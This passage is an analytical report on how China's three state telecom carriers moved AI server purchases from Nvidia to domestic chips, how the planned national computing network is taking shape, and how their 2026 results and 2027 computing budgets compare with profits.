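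*177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (九九, 2026) puts China Mobile's purchase of ordinary servers for 2026 and 2027 at 17.7 billion yuan, more than the 15 billion yuan total of its three supernode awards.

### Why the orders moved to Chinese chips

The US began blocking exports of Nvidia's fastest chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits. China Telecom chose the H800 when it named the winning candidates in its AI server tender on 15 October 2023. Two days later, the US Commerce Department announced tighter rules that covered the chip, so carriers could no longer count on a legal supply for their next orders.

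Nvidia could sell its slower H20 chip in China until new US restrictions in April 2025. MLex reports that private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had favoured it, while the state carriers bought foreign chips only occasionally, to meet customer demand. China's internet regulator later summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, and officials reportedly urged companies not to use it for government-related work.

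Beijing was also pushing the carriers away from foreign suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that officials had told them to remove foreign processors from the core of their networks by 2027. That order mainly threatened Intel and AMD, which make host processors, but a carrier that replaces Intel with Huawei's Kunpeng processors can naturally pair them with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete should remove foreign ones.

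The guidance can't have caused most of the change, because China Mobile had awarded its order for 7,994 servers to Huawei's partners 18 months earlier. Export controls and the general policy of self-reliance better explain that order, though the guidance did make it harder to return to Nvidia.

Nvidia chips would need consent from both the US and Chinese governments to return. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began case-by-case consideration of licences for the H200, a much faster chip than the H20. But an American licence doesn't override Chinese restrictions on buyers, and China Mobile's supernode tenders later that year still went to suppliers of domestic systems.

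### The large clusters

Some of China Mobile's early centres relied mainly on foreign chips. MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* describes one of the 12 centres the company ran, which had nearly 4,000 accelerators, 33% of them domestic, and a capacity of one EFLOPS. If the foreign two-thirds had been H100s or H800s, they alone would have supplied more than 2.6 EFLOPS, so most of them must have been older or slower models.

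China Mobile then concentrated on a few very large sites. Hohhot and two other centres were to provide the equivalent of almost 60,000 accelerators, an average of about 20,000 each, according to Yicai Global's *China Mobile Opens World's Biggest Super Computing Hub Run by Global Carrier*. Hohhot has used chips from Biren, a Shanghai designer, and the two Ascend purchases of April and August 2026 add 10,048 accelerators there. Cambricon, another Chinese chip company, helped build the Harbin centre.

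China Telecom opened a cluster of 10,000 domestic accelerators at Lingang in Shanghai in 2024, according to a release by its cloud subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud (2024). It has since worked with Huawei on an Ascend supernode centre in Shaoguan, in Guangdong province. Huawei's partners win most of the headquarters tenders, but China Telecom's chips at Xining in western China come mainly from Alibaba's T-Head and smaller Chinese companies including MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame.

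China Mobile plans to have a cluster of 100,000 domestic accelerators with more than 100 EFLOPS of computing power by 2028. That requires an average of about 1,000 teraFLOPS per chip, roughly the H100's FP16 rating and three times that of an Ascend 910B. Unless the company is counting at a lower precision, it will need Chinese chips much faster than the 910B.

### What the carriers give up

Software is the most immediate obstacle to switching from Nvidia to Ascend, since customers have to adapt their programs to CANN. Reuters notes that chips from Baidu and some other Chinese companies are more compatible with CUDA than Ascend is, so switching to them takes less work. This may be why China Mobile reserved a third of its 2025 inference purchase for CUDA-compatible machines. It rents computing to outside companies and can't rewrite all their programs.

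Ascend chips were also slower, as China Telecom's minimum speeds show. Supernodes are partly meant to address this. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argues that clusters of domestic chips can match the best results elsewhere. Clustering can make up for slow individual chips, but the buyer needs more chips and more networking, and probably more electricity, to do the same work.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese clusters can handle large training jobs. Ding, Zhang, Niu and colleagues tested a cluster of 10,000 domestic accelerators and concluded that it could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters and support training with trillions (*云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, 2024). Several of them work for China Mobile. 神州鲲泰 says it supplied Kunpeng-and-Ascend racks to train China Mobile's own Jiutian model. These accounts, which come from the buyer and a seller, make it hard to claim that Ascend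 can't train large models, but they don't establish that it does so as cheaply or reliably as Nvidia hardware.

Chip supply may be a harder limit than chip speed. US controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, and The Next Web notes that demanding AI training still depends on parts that China struggles to make at scale. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS warned that carriers could waste scarce computing power by developing their own models. Yet China Mobile's October 2026 tender required delivery of its 20,480 accelerators within 30 days. Suppliers would probably not have accepted that deadline without chips in stock or firm production slots, so a large state buyer could apparently get chips even if others faced shortages.

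None of the three carriers publishes how many of its accelerators come from Huawei, Nvidia or other makers, but China Mobile's tenders allow a rough estimate. Its two 2024 awards came to 9,244 servers. If each held eight Ascend 910B chips running at about 320 teraFLOPS apiece, they would supply 23.7 EFLOPS. Wallstreetcn puts China Mobile's self-built capacity in mid-2025 at 33.3 EFLOPS, 23.2 more than the company had reported for the end of 2023. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the chip's speed is uncertain and the company may not have ordered every server, but Ascend probably supplied well over half of the capacity China Mobile owned by then. China Mobile also rented 28 EFLOPS from other companies, bringing its total to 61.3, and its tenders don't show which chips the rented machines use.

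## The state computing network and larger budgets since June 2026

In March 2026 the three carriers planned another year of smaller budgets. By November China Mobile planned to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027, over two and a half times its computing budget for 2026. In between, the central government began drafting plans for a national network of data centres that would cost far more than the carriers could pay on their own.

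### One reported plan and several published ones

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. According to Reuters' *China prepares $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the planning commission and other agencies were drafting a plan for connected computing hubs. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and link them. Local suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of the technology. The discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* adds that the network would be ready in 2028 instead of 2030 and funded mainly by government bonds.

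The bonds matter because the three carriers could operate a network of this size but not finance it themselves. It would cost 2 trillion yuan over five years, or 400 billion a year, while the carriers together planned capital spending of about 260 billion in 2026, including about 81 billion on computing. It is still unclear who would own the sites, and therefore whose profits the depreciation would reduce.

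The government does not appear to have published or approved this plan since. Its published plans are less specific about the carriers. The "six networks" (六张网) programme involves around 7 trillion yuan of investment in water, electricity, computing, next-generation communications, urban pipes and logistics. That total may include some or all of the 2 trillion yuan, so the two sums shouldn't be added together.

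The industry ministry's June 2026 guidelines deal mostly with connections. Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) reports a 2028 target of more than 75% coverage for city networks that reach computing within one millisecond. The guidelines also call for faster backbone lines, at 400 and 800 gigabits per second, and better routes between the computing hubs.

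In September the ministry published a five-year plan for the communications sector. Under the plan, investment in information infrastructure would total 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, and intelligent computing capacity would reach 9,800 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, so capacity would need to grow by about 40% a year to reach the 2030 figure.

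The three carriers hold about a tenth of that national capacity, assuming the ministry's figure uses the same numerical precision as theirs. China Mobile had 112.7 EFLOPS in June, China Telecom had 70.8 of its own, and China Unicom reported 45 for the end of 2025. If they did end up running most of the sites in a 2 trillion yuan programme, their role in Chinese computing would change far more than it has so far through their own budgets.

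China Unicom's role is the least clear. The accounts of Bloomberg's report name only China Mobile and China Telecom, but they use the words "such as", so China Unicom may also be included. In its half-year release, China Unicom (2026) describes its sites as part of the national network and lists the six networks among the reasons for its spending.

### What the carriers do in the network

If a company in Shanghai needs 500 accelerators for a week, there must already be a data centre with enough accelerators and power, and a line that can carry the company's data there. A platform then has to find 500 free accelerators that can run the company's code, reserve them, start the job and bill the company.

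Construction is the most advanced part. China Mobile arranges its sites in layers: four areas of heavy demand, a set of central nodes, 31 provincial nodes and many small sites near users. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists 16 campuses of roughly 100 megawatts each, four clusters of 10,000 accelerators, and a total power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts. The company had reported 3.2 gigawatts of rack capacity for the end of 2025. It can't have built the difference in six months, so the new figure probably measures something broader than installed racks.

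The links between computing hubs are also working. The ministry counts more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and other key regions, and China Unicom has a 400-gigabit optical network between hubs. According to China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026), data takes less than 12 milliseconds on average to travel between the company's computing nodes. The state's target for travel between hubs was 20 milliseconds.

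Next, the centres have to register what they have. In September the ministry announced that it could monitor computing capacity across the country, which lets officials see where the capacity is but not necessarily send jobs to it. To make that possible, the ministry has approved 17 regional nodes for "computing interoperability", though its chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, was still talking about building them. China Telecom has gone further on its own platform, XiRang, which handles more than 20 types of chip and covers 118.8 EFLOPS, including 48 EFLOPS that belong to other companies.

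Each carrier also has software for scheduling jobs. China Mobile has installed its "Computing Network Brain" on national, hub and regional platforms, and China Unicom reports that it trains and runs models across regions on a mix of chip types, though it doesn't disclose how often. There is much less evidence of a common pool in which a China Mobile customer could automatically get spare China Telecom chips. In November China Mobile's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, still described unified scheduling as work to be done, according to DoNews's text of his speech, *网络强基 智能共创* (2026).

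The national network will probably be most useful for inference, at least at first. A question to a chatbot is a few kilobytes of text, and any centre with the model loaded can answer it. Large training runs still need thousands of chips in one place.

Customers can rent racks from the carriers for their own machines, rent the carriers' chips, or buy tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. China Telecom sells token packages nationwide through a service with 142 models. China Unicom has plans for individuals and companies and offers over 200 models. China Mobile set up a Token Office in the first half of 2026 but was still running pilots in August.

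Customers can already buy computing power from any of the three companies, and each company can move at least some work between its own data centres, but the single national grid in the reported plan doesn't exist yet.

### The results for 2026 so far

Computing spending rose sharply at all three carriers in the first half of 2026, while profits fell.

| First half of 2026 | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
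|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex, billion yuan | 61.0 | 32.4 | 24.1 |
| Computing capex, billion yuan | 15.6 | about 16 | about 8.9 |
| Growth in computing capex | 71% | 97% | over 80% |
| Computing share of capex | 26% | nearly half | 37% |
| Net profit, billion yuan | 78.9 | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| Change in net profit | −6.3% | −14.9% | −34.6% |

China Mobile's total capital spending rose by 4.5% in the first half of 2026, the first sign of an end to its cuts. TMTPost's *中国移动上半年资本开支610亿元，算力投入大幅加码、通信网投入收缩* (2026) reports that it spent 6.5 billion yuan more on computing than a year earlier and 4.1 billion yuan less on the communications network. China Telecom's total fell by 5.3%, according to CFi.CN's *中国电信分红率提至75% 智能算力驱动增长* (2026). China Telecom's computing figures come from a CFi.CN summary of brokers' research and are less certain than the other figures. If they are right, the company spent over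 60% of its 25.5 billion yuan computing budget for 2026 in six months, and will either spend more slowly in the second half or exceed the budget.

Economic Information Daily's *三大运营商上半年通信业务承压* (2026) reports that China Mobile has decided to add to its planned spending on computing and its AI network under a "flexible" budget, but does not say by how much. To stay within its original total budget of 136.6 billion yuan, the company would have to spend 18% less in the second half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. It could do that by cutting spending on the communications network more deeply, but exceeding the total looks plausible.

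China Mobile's profit fell faster in the third quarter, by 12.2%, and was down 7.9% over the first nine months, according to its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Nearly all of the quarter's fall came from a swing in one-off items, including a pre-tax loss of 3.1 billion yuan on financial investments. Without those items, profit fell 0.2%.

### China Mobile's plan for 2027

Chen announced the 2027 plan at an industry conference in Guangzhou on 6 November 2026. Eastmoney's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026) gives total procurement of more than 500 billion yuan, computing investment of more than 100 billion, and more than 100 billion for buying and reselling phones and other devices.

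Procurement covers much more than capex, including goods for resale and running costs, so it can be more than three times China Mobile's whole capital budget for 2026. The subheading of Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) misleadingly calls the 500 billion "investment".

Even the 100 billion may not all be capex, since China Mobile rents computing as well as buying it. If it is all capex, spending on the communications network falls by another 20%, and the other budget lines stay the same, total capex would be about 183 billion yuan, just under the 2022 peak of 185.2 billion. Capex and dividends at the 2025 level would together require about 287 billion yuan in a year, compared with the 232.9 billion that China Mobile's operations generated in 2025. The company could cover the gap from its financial investments. *中国移动前三季度净利同比降7.9%，云算力等其他业务收入增长近10%* (李, 2026) puts these at about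 431 billion.

Chen also promised that computing capacity would double in each of the next two years, which would take it from 112.7 EFLOPS in June to about 225 and then 450. The first doubling would cost about 0.9 billion yuan per EFLOPS if it used the whole 100 billion yuan. China Telecom's computing budget was equivalent to 1.9 billion yuan per EFLOPS in 2025 and roughly 0.65 billion in the first half of 2026, so the target is at least consistent with the planned spending.

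Chen said three of the gigawatt-scale parks would start in 2026 and two in 2027, as quoted by both Caixin and Eastmoney. Caixin's subheading reverses these numbers, but the quotation is better evidence. Chen gave a total of seven, so the other two must date from before 2026. Caixin reports that the three parks starting in 2026 should together deliver 1.5 gigawatts, so they won't start at full size.

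### Does the spending pay?

China Mobile's revenue from intelligent computing rose 130.1% to 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. That was 1.2% of revenue from its main businesses and about a third of its capital spending on computing in the same six months. That spending also supports cloud services and data centres, so comparing it with intelligent computing revenue alone is a little unfair. Revenue from all computing services was 52.9 billion yuan, up about 6.5 billion.

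Another test is revenue per unit of capacity. China Mobile averaged about 103 EFLOPS over the half-year, so its annualised revenue from intelligent computing was roughly 0.1 billion yuan per EFLOPS. China Telecom's Kunpeng servers cost 0.63 billion yuan per EFLOPS in 2023. At those rates, revenue would take about six years to cover the price of the servers, excluding electricity, buildings and staff. The true return is probably better, because China Mobile uses some of its capacity itself and may book related income elsewhere. But it would have to be considerably better to justify servers that last five years.

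Depreciation hasn't yet hurt profits. In the half-year it was flat at China Mobile, at 95.4 billion yuan, and fell slightly at China Telecom, to 51.4 billion. But companies start depreciating an asset only when it is ready for use, and the value of China Mobile's unfinished construction grew from 61.8 billion yuan to 97.6 billion in nine months. A 100 billion yuan investment, split equally between servers lasting five years and buildings and power equipment lasting 20, would add 12.5 billion a year to depreciation. That is more than China Mobile's intelligent computing business, which at its current rate brings in 10.6 billion a year in revenue.

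Profits fell mainly because the older business declined, and a tax increase caused part of that decline. From January 2026, the government raised value-added tax on mobile data, messaging and broadband from 6% to 9% (张, 2026, *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*). Carriers report revenue after this tax, so if a customer's bill stays the same, the carrier's revenue falls by about 2.8%. China Mobile's communications revenue fell by 5.7%, or 21 billion yuan, so the tax explains at most about half of the drop.

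China Mobile says its profit grew if the tax change is excluded. This is possible because profit fell by 5.3 billion yuan, and the tax could have reduced profit by up to about 8 billion yuan after income tax. But profit without one-off items fell by 8.6 billion yuan, or 11.0%, according to China Mobile's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), so the growth seems to depend on investment gains and similar items. At China Unicom, the timing of staff costs also lowered profit, and the company expects profit to fall much less for the full year.

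Token sales are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Another CFi.CN summary puts daily use of China Telecom's token service at over 1 trillion, presumably tokens. At an assumed price of 2 yuan per million tokens, that would bring in about 0.7 billion yuan a year, compared with the company's main-business revenue of 244 billion yuan in six months.

Officials worry about whether all this capacity will be used. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under the industry ministry, said that policy attention had moved from building computing facilities to whether companies can find and use them. The carriers say demand exceeds supply. China Mobile reports utilization of over 90% and China Telecom 94%. Before DeepSeek, China Mobile's GPUs ran at 20%. But China Mobile's current figure covers only resources in service, and neither company explains whether it counts a rented but idle chip as used.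 China Unicom's racks were just over 74% full.

China Mobile signed more than 20 billion yuan of new intelligent computing contracts in the half-year, nearly four times its revenue from the business. These contracts are better evidence of demand, although some may run for several years.

The carriers also face competition from cloud firms such as Alibaba, which sells its own models on its own cloud and designs some of its own chips. The carriers mostly resell other companies' models, but they have land, power, fibre and close ties to government customers, and China Mobile's public cloud recently entered the top three in China by revenue. They can also rent space to the cloud firms, and a tenant that brings its own chips bears the risk that they become obsolete. China Mobile's revenue from AI data centres rose by 486% in the first half, and Chen has offered to build customised gigawatt-scale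 parks with partners.
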